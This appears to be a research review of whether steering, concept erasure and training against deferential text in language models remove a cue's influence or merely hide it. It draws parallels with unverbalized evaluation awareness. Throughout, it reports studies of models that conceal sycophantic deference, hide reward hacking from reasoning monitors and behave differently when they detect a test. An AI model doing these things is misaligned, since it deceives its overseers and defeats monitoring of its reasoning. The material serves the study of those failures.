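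In the three-coordinate example, removing two more directions in this way would delete both the user's letter and the model's own answer, because deference is stored in the relation between them. Avitan and colleagues found little damage of this kind. Accuracy on a second property of the same data, the preferred answer, fell by 0.9 points on average. But they took their sycophancy labels from a published set of questions and did not test whether a cue had changed the model's answer.

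Other concepts were harder. Over sycophancy, gender and safety together, LEACE left the nonlinear probe 18.6 points above chance, and Obliviator left it 4.0 points above. The full method of Avitan and colleagues, which repeatedly retrains a nonlinear probe and moves each activation against it, left about 0 points when they allowed accuracy on the second property to fall by up to 3 points. (It kept to that limit in 37 of the 39 combinations of model and concept.)

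These results don't refute a conjecture by Belrose and colleagues, who doubt that anyone can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. A score at chance shows only that the probes researchers tried couldn't detect the concept, and a larger probe or one trained on more data might do better.

The scores also come from stored activations, taken from a single layer halfway through each model. Avitan and colleagues did not put the edited activations back into the models to see whether the models' answers changed. Doing this with Obliviator may require further work, because its output can have a different number of dimensions from the original. Simai and colleagues edited a model's activations while it wrote, to make its text less toxic. They found that replacing whole activations at every token can let reconstruction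 errors build up, so they kept each original activation and added only the difference between two decoded versions of it, one for toxic text and one for non-toxic text. This is closer to steering than to erasure, because anything the decoder failed to capture stays in the activation.

### Deferring, and knowing what the user said

A developer who wants to erase a cue must choose whether to erase a concept about the model's behavior ("the model is deferring") or one about the prompt's content ("the user said B"). MONICA and most of the sycophancy vectors use contrast sets of deferential and independent sentences, which target the concept about behavior.

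In the three-coordinate example, LEACE removes the first coordinate, which represents deference, but leaves the second, which contains the letter the user chose. The next layer could copy that letter into the answer, and the model would then follow the user without representing this as deference. The gradual bias that *Thought Branches* found in reasoning that never mentions the professor might survive erasure in a similar way.

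If a developer erased the user's letter instead, LEACE would set the second coordinate to 0.5 in all four cases and leave the first unchanged. A nonlinear classifier could still recover the user's letter, because it is the same as the model's answer if the first coordinate is 2 and the other option if it is 0. To remove both concepts, the developer would have to erase both coordinates.

Erasure in one place also doesn't stop the model from retrieving the cue again, because attention heads in every layer can copy information from earlier tokens. Suppose a developer erases "the user said B" at layer 20, but only from the tokens the model writes. At layer 21, a head can attend to the unedited activations of the words "a professor thinks the answer is B" and copy the letter into the current token. The cue can then still influence the answer, even though the erasure at layer 20 worked perfectly.

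Editing the prompt's tokens at layer 20 as well blocks this route, but the cue can still influence the answer in other ways. Each new token first passes through 20 layers in which it can attend to the unedited prompt. The model may use the cue in those layers to choose an argument for B, and the erasure then removes only the part of the result that still represents "the user said B". Once the model has written part of that argument, later tokens can attend to it as they do to any other text.

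This account follows from the architecture, but how much re-reading happens in practice is an open question. In the nearest evidence, Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT and trained new probes on the later layers. When BERT could see the words, much of the information came back, and erasure at any of the first seven layers left later probes only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. When the word in question was hidden and BERT had to infer its part of speech from context, erasure at the second layer was much more lasting, with later probes reaching only 33% to 42% accuracy. This is likely because a visible word largely determines its own part of speech, so later layers can work it out again. A professor's opinion also stays visible in the prompt, so later layers may be able to recover it too.

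Belrose and colleagues partly address this problem by erasing the concept at every layer in order. They edit the first layer's activations, run them through the second layer, compute a new eraser there, and repeat through the last layer. Computing all the erasers on the unedited model and applying them together may fail, because each edit changes what the later layers receive. Erasing in order removes the concept where later layers rebuild it in linear form, but a layer could still use nonlinear traces of it before the next edit.

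The goal of applying such an eraser to "the user said B" at every layer and every token would be to make the model unable to tell what the user suggested. If it worked, reasoning that didn't mention the suggestion would be accurate, because the suggestion would have had no influence. But the model also couldn't use a correct suggestion or answer a question about what the professor thinks. And a developer who can identify the cue well enough to label it could usually delete it from the prompt instead, which removes it from every layer and every kind of probe. Erasure is more attractive when the cue is hard to separate from text the model needs, such as when the model has to infer a preference from a user's emails.

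### What a probe's success or failure shows

A successful probe shows only that information is present, as with the phrase boundaries in BERT. After plain subtraction, a linear probe refitted at the steered layer will always do as well as before, so its success is not evidence that steering failed to change the model's behaviour.

A linear probe's failure can also be automatic. As He and colleagues note, a fully trained linear probe is guaranteed to perform at chance on the data used to compute a LEACE eraser, whatever happens on new data. Failure on new data is informative, but only about linear probes at that layer and on those tokens. The concept may still be readable with a small neural network, among answers that share a label, or from activations two layers later.

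A demanding check after steering or erasure would be to train a new nonlinear probe on questions not used to build the vector. The probe would be tested on activations at several later layers and up to the final answer, with its accuracy reported separately for right and wrong answers. If it succeeded on unsteered activations and failed everywhere on steered ones, that would be fairly good evidence that the information was gone.

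A developer could use amnesic probing to test the idea behind steering against deference more directly. They would erase deference with LEACE at every layer, ask the same questions with and without the cue, and compare the cue effect with the effect after removing equally many random directions. If the cue effect fell only under LEACE, much of the cue's influence probably depended on a linear representation of deference. If the cue effect stayed the same while acknowledgments disappeared, the representation mainly affected what the model wrote about the cue.

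No published experiment seems to have used LEACE to erase deference to a cue. Belrose and colleagues called for tests of LEACE on concepts much narrower than parts of speech, with measures of the model's behaviour, and deference to a cue would be a good candidate. Computing the eraser requires the same texts as computing a steering vector, so a developer could use one contrast set to compare LEACE with subtracting the vector.

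## Suppressing talk of being tested, a parallel case

Researchers have come closer to fully answering this question with a different cue, signs that a conversation is a test. A language model sometimes recognises these signs and says so in its reasoning, which is called verbalized evaluation awareness. It may then behave better than it would with real users. Safety researchers try to suppress this recognition to see how the model would behave without it. They then have to check whether the signs of a test influence the model's behaviour less or whether the model has only stopped mentioning them.

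### A habit that depends on the test

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write type hints during evaluation but not in deployment, meaning ordinary use. Type hints are optional notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds, so they give a harmless sign of when the model is treating a situation as a test. The first stage of training used documents that described the model as having this habit, along with others that described a cue that always means a test. The cue is a fictional evaluation company called Wood Labs, according to Kroiz, Kocher and Hua in *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?* Hua and colleagues then reinforced the habit with further training on coding tasks.

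The influence of the test can now be measured without reading the model's reasoning:

gap = P(type hints | signs of a test) − P(type hints | signs of ordinary use)

This is the same measure as the cue effect, with type hints in place of the cued option. Refusals of harmful requests would be a worse measure, because developers directly train models to refuse them, and an intervention can change refusals without changing the model's representation of its situation.

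### Type hints without the talk

In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a 2026 workshop paper, Montoya, Haskins and Adams took models with the same habit and resampled their reasoning until it contained no detected mention of evaluation. An Nvidia Nemotron model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like contexts than in deployment-like ones. The remaining gap was 65.3 points in a smaller Qwen3.5 model, which plainly could respond to the test-like context without mentioning evaluation.

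The 7.0 points are harder to interpret, because the paper's abstract doesn't give the gap before suppression. If that gap was 10 points, suppression left most of the test's influence in place, but if it was 60, suppression removed nearly all of it.

A small study from the UK AI Security Institute, *measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval*, used a related Nemotron model that had been through only the document training. With reasoning on, the model used type hints in about 70% of responses when the prompt announced an evaluation and 12% when it announced deployment. Nearly all of the difference came from responses that mentioned the evaluation, but it did not seem to depend entirely on the mention. When the researcher resampled those responses until none mentioned the evaluation, about half still contained type hints. That would put the overall rate at around 40%, leaving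 roughly half of the gap.

If Montoya and colleagues' Nemotron model also started with a gap of 58 points, suppression removed almost nine tenths of it. That starting gap is very uncertain, since other versions of the model trained by Hua and colleagues used type hints much less reliably, and the UK results were sensitive to the exact wording of the prompts.

When the model in the UK study was told to answer without reasoning, it used type hints in about 25% of responses under evaluation and 11% in deployment. The test therefore had more influence when the model reasoned with mentions of being tested removed than when it didn't reason at all. The study's explanation is that the model can still reason towards type hints, for instance by considering professional coding standards, without writing that it is in a test. This resembles the "nudged reasoning" that *Thought Branches* found with a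 professor's suggestion.

### When saying it strengthens it

Suppressing the words may still remove part of the behaviour. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, another workshop study, separated the direction for recognising a test from the direction for acting on it. Steering a test model along a direction for recognition increased its test behaviour without a proportional increase in mentions, so recognition can affect behaviour without being mentioned. But combining steering with ablation, which removes a component from the activations, gave results indicating that verbalization reinforces the change in behaviour. A plausible reason is that once the model has written "this looks like a test", it can attend to that sentence at every later token.

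Here is an invented example of what this would mean for suppression. Suppose a sign of a test raises the rate of some behaviour by 20 points in responses that don't mention the test and by 50 points in responses that do, and that 60% of responses mention it. The total effect is

0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 38 points

If a developer suppresses every mention and changes nothing else, the sign's effect falls by nearly half, to 20 points. The part of the effect that a reader of the reasoning can't see grows from 8 points to 20, even though the smaller total looks like partial removal.

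The effect of mentioning a test also depends on what the model says is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* compares reasoning in which Qwen3-32B treats the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions with reasoning in which it sees a test of its boundaries. On a set of safety questions, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often with the first framing than the second. Of 11 such statements inserted into reasoning that hadn't mentioned a test, 10 shifted compliance in the predicted direction. An intervention that removes both framings could therefore change many individual answers while leaving average compliance the same.

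The same could happen with a professor's opinion. "The professor is an expert, so B" and "the professor says B, but I should check" both mention the cue, but they probably push the answer in opposite directions.

### Vectors from situations

Hua and colleagues built their steering vector from prompts that describe a situation, not from the model's statements. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reused Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to an AI evaluator and the other tells it that it is talking to a real user. The vector is the difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token, averaged over the pairs. It is computed without any of the model's reasoning, so it can't pick up the model's habit of saying that it is being tested, although it may pick up the word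 "evaluator".

Hua and colleagues also took the vector from the original model, before the training on type hints, so it couldn't reflect the behavior they were measuring. Steering with it made the trained model behave in evaluations as it would in deployment. Kroiz and colleagues found that such a vector also raised and lowered the use of type hints when the model was told not to reason. They discarded 17% of the responses in their main no-reasoning experiment because the model reasoned anyway, but the result suggests the vector doesn't work only by changing what the model writes about the test.

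A later experiment shows how strong this kind of vector can be. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it takes a prompt to be a test, without mentioning testing in its reasoning. They then steered it with a vector built from the 16 pairs. The table shows how often the sign appeared.

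| Prompts | Unsteered | Steered toward deployment | Steered toward evaluation | Told "not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 90.6% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 63.2% | 37.9% | 62.6% | 0.9% |
| Real users' chats (WildChat) | 14.8% | 0.9% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7% | 0.2% | 56.4% | 0.3% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 0.2% | 40.8% | 0.0% |

Steering toward deployment almost eliminated the sign on datasets where the model seldom wrote it. It had less effect on exam questions, whose format shows that they are a test. The rate fell by about two fifths on BIG-Bench Hard and by less than a tenth on MMLU. One sentence in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) worked better than steering on nearly every dataset. A vector from situations can clearly change behaviour that the reasoning doesn't mention,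 but it may be too weak against a strong cue.

### Neurons from statements

The closest parallel to steering against deferential sentences is *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, by Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026). They collected sentences in which reasoning models wrote that they were being tested, and compared each neuron's values on those sentences with its values on the rest of the same responses. A neuron here is a single number inside a layer that multiplies a fixed vector added to the model's activations. They then fixed the neurons that differed most at their average values on the rest of the responses.

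Without the intervention, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. Holding 5,000 neurons fixed reduced this to at most 1.4%, while holding random neurons fixed had little effect.

The effect on behaviour depended on the size of the intervention. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, fixing 1,000 neurons made mentions of being tested much rarer on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks, while the refusal rate stayed about the same. Fixing more neurons also lowered the refusal rate. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues also tried a vector built from contrasting prompts, following Hua and colleagues. It lowered refusals but only weakly reduced mentions on AgentHarm. On the same model and benchmark, the neuron intervention, derived from statements, first affected what the model wrote, while the vector, derived from situations, affected what the model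 did more than what it wrote.

The fall in refusals did not come mainly from the missing sentences. On questions where the model mentioned no test with or without the intervention, fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% for random neurons. To find out why, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues added a version of the intervention that leaves the activations unchanged along a direction associated with refusal. If A is the refusal rate without intervention, B the rate with it, and C the rate with this gentler version, then

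B − A = (C − A) + (B − C)

The last term, the part caused by acting directly on the refusal direction, made up 48% to 57% of the drop. They split C − A by whether the original response had mentioned a test. Responses that had mentioned one contributed 4% to 10% of the drop, and the rest contributed 39% to 47%.

Mentions of a test may still matter when they occur, despite the 4% to 10% figure. Many responses never mentioned a test, so removing mentions could affect only some answers. If the two framings in *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* also occur in QwQ-32B, their effects could also partly cancel.

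The direct effect on refusal is the more worrying result for deference. About half of the change in behaviour came from this effect, which didn't depend on whether the model recognised the test. A vector against deference could similarly change behaviour by making the model generally contrary. The main experiments also measured refusal only on safety benchmarks. To know whether the intervention made the test matter less or just made the model more compliant everywhere, one would need to try the same requests in a setting that doesn't look like a test.

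### Finding awareness that the model doesn't mention

After Montoya and colleagues suppressed all mentions of evaluation, linear probes still distinguished test-like from deployment-like contexts, with an AUROC of 0.81 on the Nemotron model's responses and 0.71 on the Qwen model's. The probes were trained only on texts that weren't about coding, so they had not learned to recognise type hints. But they detect whether the cue is present, which doesn't establish that the model relies on it.

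Donnelly and colleagues set the harder task of predicting from earlier activations whether the model would write the section sign. The best of their ten probes had a median score of 0.661 across four datasets. A method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.717, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.632. All three were close to chance on one of the datasets.

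Some of the failure may be due to the label. The model wrote the sign on almost every MMLU question but on only 5% of harmful requests, although the original model had said in 14% of its responses to those requests that the user might be trying to test it. The sign seems to track exam-like formats better than suspicion about a user's motives. Even so, these results make it hard to rely on a probe to confirm that a model that doesn't mention being tested is unaware of it.

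The probe score for evaluation awareness also fell when Feng, Minegishi and colleagues fixed the neurons they had selected, even before the model had written anything. On these prompts, it fell by 1.98 with 30,000 selected neurons and by 1.07 with random ones, so more than half of the 1.98 drop could be a general effect of disturbing the model.

How well a direction detects awareness is a poor guide to how well it controls awareness. The vector that steered Donnelly and colleagues' model best had a median score of 0.485 as a detector, which is no better than guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found the reverse in three other models, where probes could distinguish evaluation from deployment but adding the same direction at a single layer hardly changed behaviour. In the six models Heidari and colleagues tested, the probe's score correlated with the model's stated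 awareness at less than 0.19 at every layer. Yet steering four of these models toward evaluation could raise stated awareness by about 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. So a developer can't choose a vector for steering against deference by picking the best probe.

### What developers make of steering

AI developers have begun to use such interventions to check their own safety tests. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a safety report published with a new model) has a section on inhibiting representations of evaluation awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the card, inhibiting these representations made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

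The model may be less careful about misuse when it doesn't suspect a test. But the QwQ-32B results suggest another explanation, that the vectors weakened refusal directly. That would also explain why cooperation with misuse rose while deception barely changed. The workshop study on verbalization gives this second explanation some support. It tried four steering strategies from Claude's system cards on Kimi-K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Only one transferred, and it changed awareness and harmfulness together. The review *where we are on evaluation awareness* raises the opposite problem, that steering may suppress only the awareness a model states.

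A drop in how often models mention being tested doesn't show that they recognize tests less often. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When asked afterwards, however, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes a tool that translates the model's activations into sentences. In some conversations, the tool indicated that the model took the situation for a test, though the model never mentioned this and behaved well. In others, the model seemed to recognise a test of whether it would refuse, but it complied. Unspoken awareness of being tested doesn't shift behaviour in one consistent direction, so detecting it isn't enough to correct a test result.

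*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that by November 2026 such tools linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit conversations for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the system card gives little idea of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is the cue effect again, and it can be measured from the model's behaviour. In a tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

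### Applying this to deference

The clearest lesson for deference is to try building the steering vector from situations instead of deferential sentences. A developer would ask the same questions with and without a professor's opinion, vary which option the professor endorses, and average the differences in activations. The resulting vector would be less likely to target the wording of deference.

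Steering against the cue itself might still fail, for a reason that doesn't arise with evaluation awareness. Whether a conversation is a test is a single fact, and one vector can represent it. A professor's opinion also names an option by its letter. If the option varies across the prompts used to build the vector, averaging cancels the letter and leaves a vector for "somebody has given an opinion". Subtracting that vector would leave the letter available to later layers, just as erasing deference would.

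I also would not use the size of any gap in the trained test models to predict how much cue following will survive steering. These models learned their habit from documents that state it as a rule, which may make them unusually likely to write down when the rule applies. Deference may depend less on being put into words, because copying a professor's answer takes less reasoning than working out that a prompt is a test. But it could also depend more on it, because "I will go with the professor" commits the model to an answer, while "this is a test" does not by itself call for type hints.

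Losing the mentions also has different consequences in the two cases. Evaluators steer a model only during a test, then examine its behavior. A developer who steers against deference would steer the model in everyday use, where people read the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer.

Montoya and colleagues and the UK study removed mentions of being tested by resampling, which selects among responses that the unchanged model can write. Steering changes the model's activations, so it might also weaken the cue's influence. Resampling is therefore a useful baseline for a test of deference. If the model follows the cue as often after steering as it does when resampling removes the deferential sentences, there is no evidence that steering did more than remove the words.

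## Training a model against deferential text

Instead of steering a model every time it answers, a developer could train it to stop writing deferential sentences. Training carries a risk that a fixed steering vector does not, because it selects for whatever lowers the score a judge gives the text.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question, a rule gives each one a reward, and an update makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. A simple rule against deference is

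reward = c − λ(s / 100)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, s is a judge's rating of how deferential the text is (0 to 100), and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose that λ is 1 and that the judge gives 80 to a response that openly defers to a wrong suggestion. It gives 0 both to a response that silently follows the suggestion and to an independent, correct one. Without the term c, the rewards are −0.8, 0 and 0, so training doesn't favour the independent response over the silent one. If all eight responses to a question follow the professor and three of them don't say so, training makes those three more likely. With c, training favours the independent response, provided that the model sometimes writes one. If the reward comes from users who like agreement, silently following the cue may get the highest reward.

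Subtracting αv from the activations involves no such feedback. If a fixed vector hides the cue's influence, it does so because of the contrast set it was built from, not because hiding was rewarded. But a developer who tries 100 combinations of layer and strength and keeps the one with the fewest deferential sentences is selecting for concealment. In the invented example of the first section, concealment left 25 acknowledgments and removal left 72, so this rule would favor concealment. Choosing the settings with the least hidden cue following would avoid this.

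Training searches through far more responses than steering does. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to each of 256 prompts at every step, so they scored about 205,000 responses over the 100 steps that produced their results.

### Penalizing deference

The most direct test comes from Hadida and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with a penalty on sycophancy in the chain of thought. According to a small Stanford student project with a related design, the models learned to write reasoning that the judge accepted while still giving sycophantic answers. That behavior is concealment, but the project's account gives no rates to show how complete it was.

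The project itself trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two-option science questions. In every prompt, the user said they were "pretty sure" of the wrong option. The table shows changes from the untrained model on 200 new questions. The projection measures how far a response's average activations point along a persona vector for sycophancy.

| Reward | Correct answers | Judge's deference score | Projection |
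|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +3.5 points | −2.97 | −0.06 |
| Correctness and deference penalty, first run | +5.0 points | −4.43 | +0.292 |
| Correctness and deference penalty, second run | +8.0 points | −7.48 | +0.216 |
| Correctness and penalties on deference and projection | +0.5 points | −1.69 | −2.76 |

Each question had only two options and the user always named the wrong one, so more correct answers mean less cue following. The deference penalty therefore didn't only hide the cue's influence. But rewarding correctness alone achieved much of the gain, and its score differed from the first penalized run's by only three questions. The model may also have learned to contradict the user, since always picking the other option would have earned full marks on every training question. The project didn't test the model with users who were right.

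The judge's instructions also made it possible for a model to hide its deference. The judge was told to give a low score when a response reached the user's answer on seemingly independent grounds. A model could have earned that low score by replacing "you're right, it's B" with an invented argument for B, and only the reward for correctness discouraged this.

The project's own check suggests that the projection rose because the text of the responses changed, not because the model had learned to hide a remaining tendency to please the user. When the untrained model read the first penalized run's responses, the projection rose by 0.32, about as much as when the trained model read them (0.29), so the shift was in the text rather than in how the trained weights processed it. The shift was also small, about a tenth of the usual spread between responses. A persona vector built from flattering and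 honest replies may react to tone or confidence, so text can seem less deferential to a judge and still lie slightly further along the vector.

Adding the projection to the penalty lowered the projection by more than a standard deviation, but the change in the judge's score was no longer statistically significant. The projection term could grow without limit while the judge's term could not, and the project tried only one weighting, so a better balance might have lowered both. Still, the result suggests that a lower projection does not necessarily mean less deference. About a quarter of the drop in the projection came from how the trained weights processed the text, so training can shift a model's activations in ways that lower a probe's reading.

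### Silence without a penalty on the reasoning

Concealment has been clearer under stronger training pressure. According to Turpin and colleagues' summary of Baker and colleagues (2025), models trained enough against a monitor of their reasoning learn to hide reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways) instead of giving it up.

Developers could respond by judging only the final output. Drori and colleagues (2025) found that this can still make the reasoning look safer than the behaviour is. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. A style learned for outputs can spread to the reasoning, and safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output also reinforces the reasoning. A penalty on "the professor is right" in final replies could therefore also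 remove the sentence from the chain of thought.

Reasoning can become less informative even when nothing penalizes its content. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports that a monitor's accuracy fell sharply on two tasks when the model was trained on the task reward alone, and fell further when the reward also included the monitor's score.

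In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, for example, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to be sycophantic. They rewarded it for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when summaries of past conversations showed that the user trusted AI uncritically. The trained model's reasoning rarely explained why it agreed with some users and corrected others. The researchers had deliberately chosen strategies simple enough to carry out without written reasoning, and deferring to a professor is similarly simple.

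Ordinary training reduces how often a model acknowledges hints, but the size of the drop varies. In *CRoS* (2026), training on outcomes alone lowered the average acknowledgment rate for influential hints only from 20.2% to 18.8%. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found a clearer decline when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints and then tested it with wrong hints. As training went on, the model mentioned the hint less often in answers that followed it.

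Without changing the reward, Jia and colleagues prevented this decline by letting only the chain-of-thought tokens contribute directly to the weight updates. The model then followed wrong hints about as often as under ordinary training, but explicit mentions stayed stable. Implicit mentions levelled off at around 90%, though these are weaker evidence. In the paper's arithmetic experiment, an implicit mention required only that the hinted number appear in the reasoning, and a model that gives that number as its answer would often write it anyway.

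A study of a deference penalty needs a second model trained in the same way but without the penalty. Otherwise, researchers may attribute a model's silence about the cue to the penalty when ordinary training would have caused it.

### Training on responses written without the cue

Consistency training does not use a judge. In its standard form, the developer asks the model a question without a cue, saves the response, and trains the model to give the same response when the prompt contains a cue. The model learns not to follow the cue, and because the saved response never mentions the cue, it also learns not to mention it.

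Imran and colleagues measured cue following and mentions of the cue separately in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained on prompts containing somebody else's argument for a wrong option, then tested on this cue and five others. Standard consistency training reduced cue following on the trained cue in both models, and on the other cues in Llama. In GPT-OSS-20B, average cue following on the other cues didn't change significantly, mainly because it rose when the prompt contained a planted earlier answer. Both models mentioned the cues much less often after training, even in answers that had switched to the cued option. For GPT-OSS-20B on untrained cues, this looks much like concealment, although the training affected those cues differently and the average combines them.

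The share of switched answers that mention the cue can also fall without any concealment. Suppose that 40 answers switch to the cued option before training, 30 because of the cue and 10 by chance. If the reasoning mentions the cue in 24 of the 30, the mention rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%. Now suppose that training prevents 20 of the 30 switches caused by the cue, and the reasoning still mentions the cue in 8 of the other 10. With the 10 chance switches included, the mention rate falls to 8 out of 20, or 40%. This concern applies here because the test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, which is very difficult. The untrained models answered only 11% to 13% of the questions correctly without a cue, so many answers were probably guesses.

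The method that Imran and colleagues propose as an alternative makes this explanation less likely. It trains the model to choose the cued option equally often with and without the cue, and ignores everything else in the response. If p is the rate with the cue, p₀ is the rate without it, and T is 1 for a response that gives the cued option and 0 for any other, the reward is

−(p − p₀)(T − p)

If p is 40% and p₀ is 5%, a response that gives the cued option earns −0.21 and any other response earns +0.14, whether or not it mentions the cue. On the untrained cues, training with these rewards reduced Llama's cue following as much as standard consistency training did, without a significant fall in mentions. Chance switches should have affected both methods similarly, so the training target probably caused most of the difference between them. However, GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained cue less often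 after training with the new method.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared training on responses with training on activations. They first replaced a small Gemma model's activations on a cued prompt with those from the same prompt without the cue. Doing this at every layer raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Doing it at only one layer raised the rate to 65%, which fits the earlier point that a cue's influence can bypass an edit to a single layer.

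They then trained models to reproduce the plain prompt's activations when given the cued prompt, using only the text at the end that both prompts share. This reduced sycophancy about as well as training on responses. But in Gemma-3 4B, training on responses moved the activations for cued and plain prompts further apart, even though it reduced sycophancy. Training can therefore reduce a cue's effect on the answer while increasing its effect on the activations.

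### Training models to admit a cue's influence

Developers can also train a model to acknowledge cues and accept that it will still follow some of them. Turpin and colleagues call their version verbalization fine-tuning. They found questions on which a cue had changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer without the model mentioning it. They then took the model's reasoning on the same questions without the cue, had Claude edit it to say that the cue was the reason for changing the answer, and trained Llama on the edited texts.

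They did this with two cues and tested on five others, including the professor cue. They then ran reinforcement learning with a flawed reward that favoured the cued wrong answer whenever a cue was present. By the end, all the models followed the cues almost every time. The table compares this approach with standard consistency training and no preparation. "Hidden" is the share of all answers where the cue influenced the answer but the reasoning didn't give the cue as a reason.

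| Preparation | Acknowledged before flawed reward | Hidden before | Acknowledged after flawed reward | Hidden after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 9% | 11% | 88% |
| Consistency training | 4% | 2.5% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalization training | 43% | 6% | 94% | 6% |

Before the flawed reward was introduced, consistency training worked best for someone reading the model's output. It lowered the acknowledgment rate, but it also cut the share of answers influenced by the cues from 10% to 2.5%, leaving few cases in which a cue influenced the answer without being acknowledged. Training with the flawed reward then restored the cues' influence but not the acknowledgments. For the professor cue, the acknowledgment rate fell to zero.

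Steering a finished model is closer to the situation before the flawed reward was introduced, but continuing to train the model with the steering vector in place risks creating the situation after it.

The 94% is less impressive than it looks because, late in training, the model cited the cue almost regardless of whether it had influenced the answer. Its balanced accuracy at identifying its own cue-influenced answers peaked at 77% and later fell to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. This matters little when nearly every answer follows the cue, but in ordinary use the model's acknowledgments would be a poor guide to which answers to recheck.

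*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes a method that discourages such false admissions. It favours reasoning that lets another model predict what the answer would have been without the cue. Claiming an influence that wasn't there leads to a wrong prediction, and so does hiding a real one. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, training GPT-OSS-120B this way raised the share of cue-influenced answers that a monitor detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A monitor given only the answers did about as well after training as before, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

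In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's donut and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model notes her opinion but justifies agreeing with her on moral grounds, without saying that the opinion influenced its answer. After training, it argues that eating the donut was inconsiderate, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gives the same answer as before. A vector against deference would push the model away from writing that sentence, so a developer who used both methods could undo the benefit of the training without changing any answers.

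The training may not cover every kind of influence. In Qwen3-235B, a combined score for detecting influence and avoiding false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues that recommend an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that advise against one. A model could learn to report that it followed a professor's recommendation and still not mention that it avoided an option because the professor advised against it.

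Further training can also recover some openness after a model has learned to hide what it does. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a coding model trained to evade a monitor that read its reasoning. After that training, the monitor caught only 1.4% of the model's hacks. Further training then rewarded the model when its reasoning made its output more likely than other reasoning for the same prompt did. Afterwards, the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining hacks, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. This reward might do less for deference, because a fluent argument for B already makes B likely, even if it never mentions the professor.

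Another option is to keep what the model learns in readable instructions. Biddulph and Carroll had one model repeatedly rewrite another's system prompt to increase the second model's reward, without changing its weights. When this produced frequent reward hacking, the prompt often described the strategy in detail. Deleting those descriptions reduced the hacking and improved performance by the standard the developers cared about. This worked because the deleted instructions had been causing the hacking, but a deferential sentence in a model's reasoning may not be causing the model's behaviour.
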